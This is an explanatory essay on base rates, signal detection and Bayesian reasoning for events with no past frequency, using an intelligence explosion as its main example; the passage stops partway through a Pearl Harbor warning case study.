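# Base rates for one-off transitions with no event frequency

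## How false-alarm arithmetic works and what it assumes

A base rate is the share of cases, or of time periods, in which an event is present, before considering the evidence in a particular case. If 2% of a company's employees use drugs, the base rate of drug use there is 2%. Base rates matter when deciding whether to believe an alarm, because when an event is rare enough, most alarms about it are false, even if the detector is excellent. In medicine, weather forecasting and factory inspection, people get base rates by counting.

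A one-off transition is a change that can happen at most once or has never happened, so nobody can say how often it occurs. One example is the intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that would occur once AI does the work of improving AI. Someone who hears an alarm about such a change still has to decide whether to believe it, and the usual method requires a base rate.

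The usual approach is signal detection theory, which grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar and later spread to psychology, radiology and weather forecasting. It separates how well a detector tells events from non-events, how readily it sounds an alarm, and how common the event is.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory allows two states of the world, event present or event absent, and two responses, alarm or silence. The detector can be a machine, a blood test or a person. If the event is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the event is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. McClelland (2011) points out in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* that the scheme works equally well for forecasts, as long as somebody eventually learns whether the forecast was right.

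Errors occur because evidence comes in degrees, and the same degree of evidence can come from either state of the world. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could belong to either. The doctor has to choose a cut-off, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as disease. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is in place, two probabilities describe the detector:

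- The hit rate is the probability of an alarm when the event is present or on its way.
- The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the event is absent.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the proportion of alarms that are false, here called the false-alarm share. The two can differ greatly because only the false-alarm share depends on the base rate.

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any mammogram with at least a 5% chance of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 50 of every 100 healthy women. The radiologist catches more cancers at the lower threshold but may be no better at telling a tumour from healthy tissue.

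A detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Pure guessing gives a diagonal line, since a guesser sounds the alarm equally often whether or not the event is there. Better detectors have curves that bow further up and to the left. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. It is the probability that the detector, given one case with the event and one without, correctly picks the one with the event.

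Another common measure is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average evidence in the two states, in units of standard deviation. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Scurich, John and Burns reprint some typical values: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, and 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare. At a d′ of 1, if the threshold is set so that the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, both are about 30%.

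### A drug test with a 2% base rate

McClelland illustrates the effect of the base rate with a company that screens its staff for drugs. About 2% of employees use drugs, and the test has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Sara, a randomly chosen employee, tests positive. How likely is it that she uses drugs?

Among 1,000 employees the expected numbers are these:

| | Uses drugs | Does not | Total |
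|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Test negative | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 people with a positive result, 19 are users, so the probability that Sara is a user is 19/68, or 28%. The other 49 are false alarms, so the false-alarm share is 72%, although the false-alarm rate is 5%.

The test is still a good one. Its hit rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 5% correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, higher than anything in the list that Scurich and colleagues reprint. But it has 980 opportunities to raise a false alarm and only 20 to score a hit. This imbalance also makes the percentage of correct answers a bad way to grade a detector of rare events. The drug test gets 950 of the 1,000 employees right, while a manager who ignored the test and declared everybody clean would get 980 right.

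### The same calculation in odds

The arithmetic becomes simpler in odds, that is, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the event before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is present than if it is absent. For an alarm, that is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95% over 5%, or 19. In the drug test, the prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 49, which is again 19 chances in 68.

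Alan Turing's codebreakers used this form of the rule during the Second World War. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing called the multiplier the "factor in favour of" a hypothesis. Turing also took logarithms, so that a codebreaker could add up successive pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them, and measured the total in "decibans" (ten times the logarithm to base 10). Sara's prior is about minus 17 decibans and her positive result adds about 13, so the total is about minus 4, which is below even odds.

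The odds form puts everything about the detector into the likelihood ratio and everything about the situation into the prior. So one can keep the detector as it is, with a likelihood ratio of 19, and vary only the prior:

| Prior | Posterior after an alarm | False-alarm share | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 84% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |
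| 10% | 68% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The same alarm from the same detector is close to worthless in the first row and close to conclusive in the last. For small priors, the posterior is roughly 19 times the prior, so an error in the prior carries over almost in full. Someone who assumes a base rate of 0.1% when it is really 1% will arrive at a posterior of 2% instead of 16%. A better detector helps, but when the prior is small it needs a very low false-alarm rate. Moving from a prior of 0.1% to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 999, which a detector with a 95% hit rate reaches only if it raises a false alarm less than once in a thousand quiet cases.

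The best threshold also depends on the prior and on the losses from each kind of error. Under the rule Scurich and colleagues use, the alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the prior odds against the event multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss.

### What has to repeat

To measure the inputs to this calculation, somebody needs four things:

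1. a population of cases similar enough to count together, such as employees, passengers or days;
2. a count of the cases in which the event was present;
3. a count of the cases in which it was absent;
4. trials of the detector on cases of both kinds, by someone who knows, or later finds out, which is which.

The two counts give the base rate, and the trials separately give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A laboratory could measure the latter two by trying the drug test on 100 known users and 100 known abstainers, without knowing how many users the company employs.

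The founders of the field assumed repetition, which was reasonable for the problems they studied. Swets and colleagues write that diagnostic questions are "raised repetitively", and give examples such as whether a cancer is present, whether a suitcase holds explosives, and whether an aircraft is fit to fly. They worry more about the last condition, that somebody should know the truth of every case. Surgery and autopsy settle most medical cases fairly well. The truth is much harder to establish in lie detection, because courts can reach the wrong verdict and even a confession may be untrue. They also warn against using the detector's own output to help decide what the truth was, since the detector would then be tested partly against itself.

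These conditions can fail even where cases are plentiful. For airport screening, Scurich and colleagues describe how to take one sample of low-risk passengers and another of riskier ones, give everyone a risk score, and compute the two rates at each possible cut-off. They suggest that FBI reports of suspicious behaviour could show who belongs in which group, but say such validation data might be hard to find. For the risk scores in use, they had no data to estimate accurately how well the scores separate the two groups. The error rates in their charts come from assumed bell curves.

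### Rare events and uncounted events

A low base rate and an absent one pose different problems, though both are often called "rare events". McClelland recommends signal detection theory to intelligence agencies as a way of keeping score, and describes hostile acts as "low base-rate events". Only a tiny fraction of the people who board aircraft, or who park near Times Square, are terrorists. Agencies must therefore expect many false alarms for each terrorist they detect, and the theory can help them explain this to politicians. If one passenger in a million were a terrorist, a detector as good as the drug test would raise about 53,000 false alarms for each terrorist it caught. This figure is discouraging but well defined, because passengers are numerous and an agency can count them.

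Another of McClelland's examples of a signal is that a certain dictator will fall next month. This case occurs only once, so to get a base rate the analyst has to decide which other rulers and months to count. Different choices give different answers, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

Borden (1998) had earlier met this difficulty and gone ahead anyway. *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems* applied a classification program to "indications and warning", the military task of judging from a country's visible activity whether it is about to attack. The example was a hypothetical country with a long coast near shipping lanes. Borden's database gave a probability of 0.8 that the country's fast patrol boats would be running above 60% of maximum activity if hostilities were imminent, and 0.2 in normal times. Activity above that level therefore favors imminent hostilities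 over normal operations with a likelihood ratio of 4.

The 0.8 did not come from observing a series of such countries go to war. Borden grants that reliable statistics are very hard to establish for the rare events that warning deals with, but argues that figures from subjective judgement are probably the best anyone can get. That may well be right. But the program then reported a probability of 1.0 that it would classify the country's general situation successfully. This figure describes only how well the program could distinguish the situations in Borden's own database, and the exercise supplied no evidence of how it would perform in a real crisis.

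A one-off transition is a more extreme case than a coming war, because there have been other wars. Its base rate is missing, which is different from being zero. If a company tests 1,000 employees and finds no drug users, it can conclude that drug use there is probably rare. A forecaster who has no past cases of any kind to examine can't conclude that the transition is similarly unlikely.

Novelty alone is not the obstacle, because Turing devised a way to estimate the frequency of things that have not yet appeared in a sample. Good gives the formula. Its best-known consequence is that the chance of the next animal in a survey belonging to an unseen species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 animals and 50 species have appeared once each, the chance that the next catch is a new species is about 5%. The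 method works for unseen species because the naturalist catches animals repeatedly. To apply it to a one-off transition, someone would first have to define what counts as a repeated observation.

Good also gave the standard account of the intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If that is right, nobody will be able to collect a sample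 of intelligence explosions, because the first would change the conditions under which any later one could occur.

In his essay, Good still thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century and set off the explosion. In a separate discussion of how memories and documents are retrieved, he named the probabilities of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties.

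### Probability as frequency and as credence

What "more probable than not" means for something with no past cases depends on what a probability is. On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion, so the probability of drug use among the employees is 20 in 1,000. This view suits the drug test but fails for single events. On its simplest version, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) discusses this "problem of the single case" at length and adds events that seem unrepeatable in a strong sense, such as the American Civil War and the assassination of President Kennedy.

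Some frequentists appeal instead to the proportion that would emerge over endless imaginary repetitions. Richard von Mises defined probability by such endless sequences, and therefore held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

On this view, an intelligence explosion has no base rate until it happens and a base rate of 1 afterwards. Counting years instead of explosions would give an observed frequency of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no alarm, however strong, could give anyone a reason to believe the alarm.

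The alternative is to treat a probability as a credence, a person's degree of belief. Betting is the usual way to make this exact. Your credence in an event is 30% if you think 30 cents is a fair price both to buy and to sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. You can have a credence in a single event, and there is a well-known argument that credences should obey the same mathematical rules as frequencies.

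Suppose you give a 10% probability that an intelligence explosion happens in one decade and 20% that it first happens in the next, but only 25% that it happens within those twenty years. An opponent sells you a ticket for each decade that pays $1 if the explosion first happens then, charging 30 cents for the two, and buys a $1 ticket covering all twenty years from you for 25 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and you lose 5 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and only credences that follow the probability rules protect you from one.

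So Bayes' rule works for credences as it does for frequencies. Suppose Good's "more probable than not" meant a little over 50%. An alarm that was as strong evidence as a positive drug test would then have justified a credence of a little over 95%. But this result means something different from Sara's 28%, which is a claim about a group of people that the company could check by giving all 68 a more thorough test. Good's 95% would have been a claim about what he ought to believe, given his starting point. Avoiding a Dutch book doesn't determine that starting point, so someone who started at 1% would have broken no rule and would have ended at 16%. The likelihood ratio would also have been a matter of judgement, since nobody has been able to test a detector on a real intelligence explosion.

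## Borrowing a frequency from similar events

The rules of probability leave a person's starting credence open. The usual way to settle it is to borrow a frequency from past events that resemble the one in question, which forecasters call taking the outside view. Take McClelland's dictator, who may or may not fall next month. An analyst would:

1. choose a class of past cases, say rulers who had held power for at least ten years;
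2. count the events and the non-events, here the months in which such a ruler fell and the months in which the ruler survived;
3. carry the frequency over to the new case;
4. adjust it for whatever sets this dictator apart, such as illness or a mutinous army.

If the records covered 12,000 months of rule and 60 falls (invented figures), the analyst would start at 0.5% per month and adjust. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects such classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, and defends the method with research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case, if people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later noted that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate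 and then adjust.

### The reference class problem

The difficulty is in step 1. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn wrote that every event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose, he wrote, that living in Madeira both harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with consumption. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both classes, so the estimate of whether he would benefit from going depends on which one is used.

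Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century frequentist, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works well when the classes nest, as when an insurer moves from all drivers in a city to the drivers there who are under 25. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the rule doesn't specify how many cases are needed for reliable statistics. It also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other.

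Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of 1,000 spectators only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The probability that Alfred sneaked in is 99% judging by the spectators, 10% by the Scouts and 33% by the Canadians. The narrowest class contains nobody but Alfred. (Strictly, these counts give the answer away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, so one of the ten payers must be both, and only Alfred is. With one more ticket sold, the puzzle returns.)

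Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects subjectivists, who treat probabilities as credences, even though a credence can be defined without a reference class. He examines subjectivism and the other main rivals to the frequency view, and finds that each comes in two sorts. Versions that constrain what people should believe face their own form of the problem. The remaining versions escape it, but require so little that they don't explain why a probability should guide anyone. For example, a subjectivist who accepts any coherent set of credences has no trouble with Alfred, but also has no reason to prefer 10% to 99%. A subjectivist who adds that credences should respect known frequencies has to choose which frequencies, and so faces the reference class problem again.

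Hájek thinks half of the problem dissolves because, in his view, there is no unconditional probability that Alfred sneaked in. There is one probability given that Alfred is a spectator and another given that he is a Scout, and the two don't conflict. The other half of the problem is deciding which one to act on, and that remains. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the number a credence solves nothing until we know which objective facts should constrain it.

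### Why scale doesn't help with a single event

Insurers and hospitals face this problem thousands of times a day and handle it well enough. Roth and Tolbert explain why by separating the problem of assigning an individual probability from that of making many predictions together.

Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict each patient's chance of being readmitted, and the models often disagree. The hospital picks out the patients to whom model A gives a clearly higher probability than model B. A's predictions for this group average 30% and B's average 20%, and records show that 21% of such patients came back. A's predictions are too high for this group, so lowering them reduces its average squared error. The hospital then repeats the step with the next large group on which the models differ. Each correction reduces the error of at least one model by some minimum amount,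 and the error can't fall below zero, so eventually the models no longer differ substantially on many patients. In Roth and Tolbert's example, two fairly accurate models need at most about 34,000 data points to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

With a one-off transition, the group on which the forecasters disagree has only one member. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 2% probability by some date and another gives it 20%. Whether or not it happens, the outcome will be consistent with both forecasts, and it will come too late to help. Pooling this forecast with the thousands of others the two have made doesn't help either, because the procedure could bring them to agree on 95% of the pool, and they may still disagree about the intelligence explosion.

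So the choice of reference class for a one-off event has to rest on argument. People have argued for several classes, which differ a good deal in how many cases they contain and how closely those cases resemble the event.

### Changes in the growth rate of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the class that most resembles an intelligence explosion, and it is tiny. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product, the total output of humanity, over the last two million years. The model Hanson prefers has three periods of steady exponential growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before:

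| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because in this model the shift from farming to industry is slow and was still under way when Hanson was writing, with output doubling roughly every 15 years.

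That makes two transitions. Hanson also lists an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, and counting the transition from that mode to human hunters makes three. A second model, which fits the data almost as well, adds one more transition by splitting the industrial era into one mode starting in 1730 and another starting in 1903.

Hanson then treats the past transitions as samples of the next. In the preferred model, if the next jump in speed matched an earlier one, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The samples are less helpful for predicting the date. The preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The other model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and, if brains count, 2162. In a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson concludes that a dramatic change could come within a century if one takes the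 model seriously and if the next transition resembles the old ones. The model also rests on only 54 data points, most of them inferred from population estimates. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had modelled the same history called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate.

Someone who accepts the two transitions must still decide whether to count the non-events in years or in doublings of output. There were two transitions in two million years, so the chance of another beginning in any given fifty years is about 0.005%. Those two million years contained about 26 doublings of output. At 15 years per doubling, the next fifty years would contain a little over three, and a rate of two transitions per 26 doublings puts the chance at about 23%. The second estimate is more than 4,000 times the first.

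Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, or that a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. In either case, the timing of transitions would depend on economic output rather than elapsed time, which supports counting in doublings. The theory is plausible, but there are only two transitions to test it on.

### Jumps in technological progress

The research group AI Impacts looked for a larger class of events, sudden jumps in technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. It has made a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it was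 clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

AI Impacts found 14 jumps in 38 trends that were both large and robust, caused by ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which had thousands of times more explosive force per unit of weight than anything before them.

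The count depends on what one expected beforehand. The SS *Great Eastern*, a very large steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But a steeper curve, which reaches infinity in the late 1860s, better fits the sizes of the British warships that AI Impacts used for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Of the trends, 32% contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts offers this figure only as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere selected 50 technologies roughly at random and judged that 12 had a "big" discontinuity. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as Sempere supposes for comparison, the share would be 8%.

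Both percentages cover the whole recorded history of a trend, which may be centuries, so neither is the chance of a jump in the coming decades. A better figure for that is AI Impacts' average of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 5% over fifty years. Using the wrong figure as a prior can lead to a large error. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises a prior of 5% to 50%, but it raises a prior of 32% to 90%.

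A jump may also not be the right event to count. An intelligence explosion is a lasting acceleration, but a trend can jump once and then continue at its old rate. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. This count may be more relevant, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

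### Inventions, species and organisations

Freitas-Groff used a wider range of reference classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than people causes human extinction, and the share of humanity's present resources that such AI would come to control. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of resources. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat the numbers as final.

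Four classes feed the estimate for control of resources over fifty years:

| Class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of land, living matter and so on that the species took over | under 1 in 10 billion | 50% | 6% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of assets, spending, jobs and citizens | 4.7% | 50% | 20% |
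| Major inventions | Chance that the invention transformed the world | 1.25% | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Present-day AI | Share of the economy that it could automate | 34.3% | 69.3% | 30.5% |

(The last mean can't be right, since no weighted average lies below the lowest value, and Freitas-Groff does warn of rough edges.)

The answer depends largely on the reference class. People who compare AI to a new species get a low figure on average, and people who extrapolate from present-day automation get a high one. Choices within a class matter even more. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, this suggests a one in two chance that a more intelligent newcomer wipes out a given species. But the other seven species of great ape haven't caused any extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, so the same extinctions give a figure of about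 6% for an average great ape. For an average primate, of which there are some 450 species, it is 0.1%. The way of averaging matters too. For the resources that new species take over, the geometric mean is 0.014%, some 400 times smaller than the mean in the table.

The table also mixes two kinds of quantity, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. The row for inventions gives a probability, and the other three give shares. Governments holding 20% of something doesn't imply a 20% chance of anything happening. So the range of 5% to 60% can't serve as a prior for an alarm, and only the row for inventions can go into the calculation as it stands.

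### One alarm, four borrowed priors

The two ends of that row answer the same question: will a major invention transform the world within fifty years of its arrival, on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution? The lower figure, 1.25%, comes from historic inventions in general. The higher, 17.8%, comes from inventions for which Freitas-Groff could construct a story of how they would fundamentally alter the world. Hanson's two transitions supply another pair of priors, for a neighbouring question. Each prior below meets an alarm as strong as the positive drug test, with a likelihood ratio of 19:

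| Question | Past cases | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the invention transform the world within fifty years of its arrival? | Historic inventions | 1.25% | 19% |
| | Potentially transformative inventions | 17.8% | 80% |
| Will a faster growth mode begin within the next fifty years? | Growth modes, counted in years | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| | Growth modes, counted in doublings | 23% | 85% |

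On the first question, the alarm is probably false if the prior comes from historic inventions and probably true if it comes from the potentially transformative ones. On the second question, the alarm is almost certainly false under one prior and very probably true under the other.

Reichenbach's rule favours the narrower class, inventions that could seem transformative, since AI surely belongs in it. But Freitas-Groff picked the members with hindsight. People can easily explain how the steam engine would change the world, but they have more trouble remembering the failed inventions that once had equally good stories. Leaving those out makes the frequency of success too high.

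Using the narrower class also risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone might put AI among the potentially transformative inventions because AI systems have recently begun to do AI research. If the same fact then sets off an alarm, the alarm's likelihood ratio has to be calculated within that class, where such a sign may be less surprising. Multiplying by the full 19 would use the fact once to raise the prior and again to raise the posterior.

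In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is best understood as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, much more than about the technology itself. The table partly supports this. Two people could agree on everything AI systems can now do, and on how good the alarm is, and still end up at 19% and 80%.

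### Whether any class is informative

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that we should not borrow a frequency for human extinction caused by AI, because no reference class exists. They add that this is a matter of degree. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. Past cases are a worse guide to wars and revolutions, and worse still to extinction by AI. They mention three classes that people have tried: extinct animals, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. In their view, none of these has any bearing on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

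Their counterexample is asteroids. No one has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and a well-tested physical theory relates an asteroid's size to how often one of that size arrives. They can therefore use the small impacts to estimate the frequency of catastrophic ones. Hanson's minimum-scale idea, which has only two data points, would have to support the same kind of extrapolation for growth modes.

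Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, argues that an event that seems unique can still belong to several classes of events that have happened before. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, and a forced change of currency, all of which had precedents. He makes the same point about the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

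This shows that forecasters can use the outside view even without an exact precedent. In geopolitics, a record of forecasts also shows that the method works. But Tetlock's example has three reference classes for one event, and they may not have similar frequencies, so it does not solve Venn's problem. Success with elections and treaties also does not show that the method works for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that no available frequency could compel a sceptic to accept a probability of extinction. This matters because they are writing about governments, which owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict. They object separately to estimates that rest on judgement alone. Their argument does not show that the reference classes contain no information. It also concerns extinction, whereas an intelligence explosion need not kill anyone. The farming and industrial transitions were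 at least large, lasting accelerations, so an intelligence explosion is somewhat nearer the end of their scale where past events can be counted.

Freitas-Groff makes a more modest case for the method. Critics call trading rival reference classes "reference-class tennis", and Freitas-Groff accepts that the criticism has some merit. But some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. Tom Davidson's report on when AGI might arrive relies even less on reference classes, using past cases only to set a parameter in a model.

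### Past alarms that came to nothing

Sceptics often use a different reference class, earlier alarms about technology, and argue that if most of those were false, this one probably is too. This argument is attractive when no base rate is available because it estimates the share of false alarms directly.

This approach, like any other, requires a reference class. Freitas-Groff tried three ways of counting past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction. The published estimates imply about 81 inventions on one definition, 7 on another, and 9 if similar inventions count as one. None caused extinction. To avoid a probability of exactly zero, Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. The estimated probabilities of extinction are then 0.6%, 6.3% and 5%. This tenfold range comes entirely from deciding what counts as a threatening invention.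 All three counts also depend on which inventions look threatening to a modern reader. Counting the alarms people raised at the time would produce yet another class.

A narrower class would contain only forecasts of runaway growth. It would include Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not come true. It would also include a 1960 population curve in which the number of people alive becomes infinite early in the twenty-first century. Hanson cites that curve as an infamous warning against taking one's model too literally. But Good's forecast failed on its date, and the event could still happen later.

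The class also has to include alarms that came true, because otherwise the frequency of correct alarms will always be zero. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds before 1957 could have foreseen the jump that came with the first intercontinental missile. Nobody can collect correct alarms about human extinction, since the extinction would have left no one to record them.

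## Using a degree of belief as the base rate

If no past frequency seems trustworthy, a person can still use a credence, or degree of belief, as the base rate. The philosopher Frank Ramsey (in 1926), the mathematician Bruno de Finetti (in the 1930s) and the statistician Leonard Savage (in 1954) worked out how to assign credences to events that happen only once. All three measured the strength of a person's beliefs by the choices that person would make. You may not know how strongly you believe that an intelligence explosion is coming, but you can usually tell which of two gambles you prefer.

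### How choices reveal a credence

De Finetti measured a person's degree of belief in an event by the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. This works badly if the event would change what a dollar is worth to you. Suppose your credence in an intelligence explosion within ten years is 30%, but you expect money to matter only half as much to you afterwards, because machines would supply most of what you need. The ticket is then worth 15 cents to you, and anyone who infers your credence from the price will get 15%. If you expect the explosion to kill you, you will pay nothing for the ticket, no matter how likely you think the explosion is.

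Ramsey knew that money is a poor measure of how much a person values things, so his method measures that first. It starts with an event that the person doesn't care about and thinks as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. If you are indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a coin toss for a car or nothing, the bicycle is worth half as much to you as the car. More choices of this kind give a scale of values, which can then be used to measure beliefs. Say a car is worth 100 to you, a holiday 30 and nothing 0. If you are indifferent between getting the holiday for certain and getting the car only if some event occurs, your credence in the event is 30%.

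Savage derived probabilities from preferences alone. Suppose someone can choose between winning $1,000 if an intelligence explosion begins within ten years and winning $1,000 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If they prefer to bet on the explosion when 10 balls are red, and on the urn when 20 are, their credence in the explosion lies between 10% and 20%. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected value, using a single set of probabilities and a scale of values. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the "sure-thing principle", is that a choice between two options doesn't depend on the cases where both give the same outcome.

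But a person's choices single out one set of probabilities only if the prize is worth the same to them whatever happens. $1,000 is worth roughly the same whoever wins an election, but it may be worth much more or less if an intelligence explosion happens than if it doesn't. So bets on an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence of what people believe than bets on an election.

### What coherence requires

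Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Coherence doesn't determine a person's prior, but it does limit which beliefs they can hold together. Suppose someone thinks that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19 for an intelligence explosion, and that hearing it would leave them 60% sure of one. Those two numbers imply a prior of about 7%. If they also claim a prior of 2%, they have to change at least one of the three numbers to be coherent.

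Coherence also rules out expecting to change your mind in a particular direction. If you are sure that next year's news will make you more worried, you should already be more worried. With a prior of 2% and an alarm as accurate as the drug test, there is a 6.8% chance that the alarm will sound and raise your probability to 28%, and a 93.2% chance that it will stay silent and lower your probability to 0.1%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is your prior of 2%.

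None of this makes a credence accurate, and two perfectly coherent people can still start at 0.001% and 90%.

When a degree of belief replaces the base rate, the formula stays the same, but the drug test's "72% of alarms are false" becomes "I am 72% confident that this alarm is false", because there is only one alarm and it is either true or false. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate also become degrees of belief. The hit rate is how strongly you would expect this alarm if the explosion were on its way, and the false-alarm rate is how strongly you would expect it if the explosion were not.

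### An analyst waiting for one attack

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, carried out this kind of calculation for a real one-off event, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. They imagine a US Navy analyst who is trying to work out where Japan's aircraft carriers are going. The Navy last picked up radio signals from the carriers on 26 November. The analyst needs four kinds of input:

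- a probability for each of six possible targets, and for whether the fleet has orders to sail at once or may delay;
- the chance that the fleet moves from one part of the Pacific to the next in each half-day;
- the chance of hearing nothing from the fleet, depending on where it is;
- the cost of a missed attack, the cost of an alert, and how much warning the defenders need.

Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the priors themselves, after reading what American commanders and their staffs wrote at the time. They gave Oahu a prior of 6.2%. After the breakdown of talks with Japan and reports of two new Japanese task forces, the probability rose to 9.5%, while Manila Bay in the Philippines was at 85.5%.

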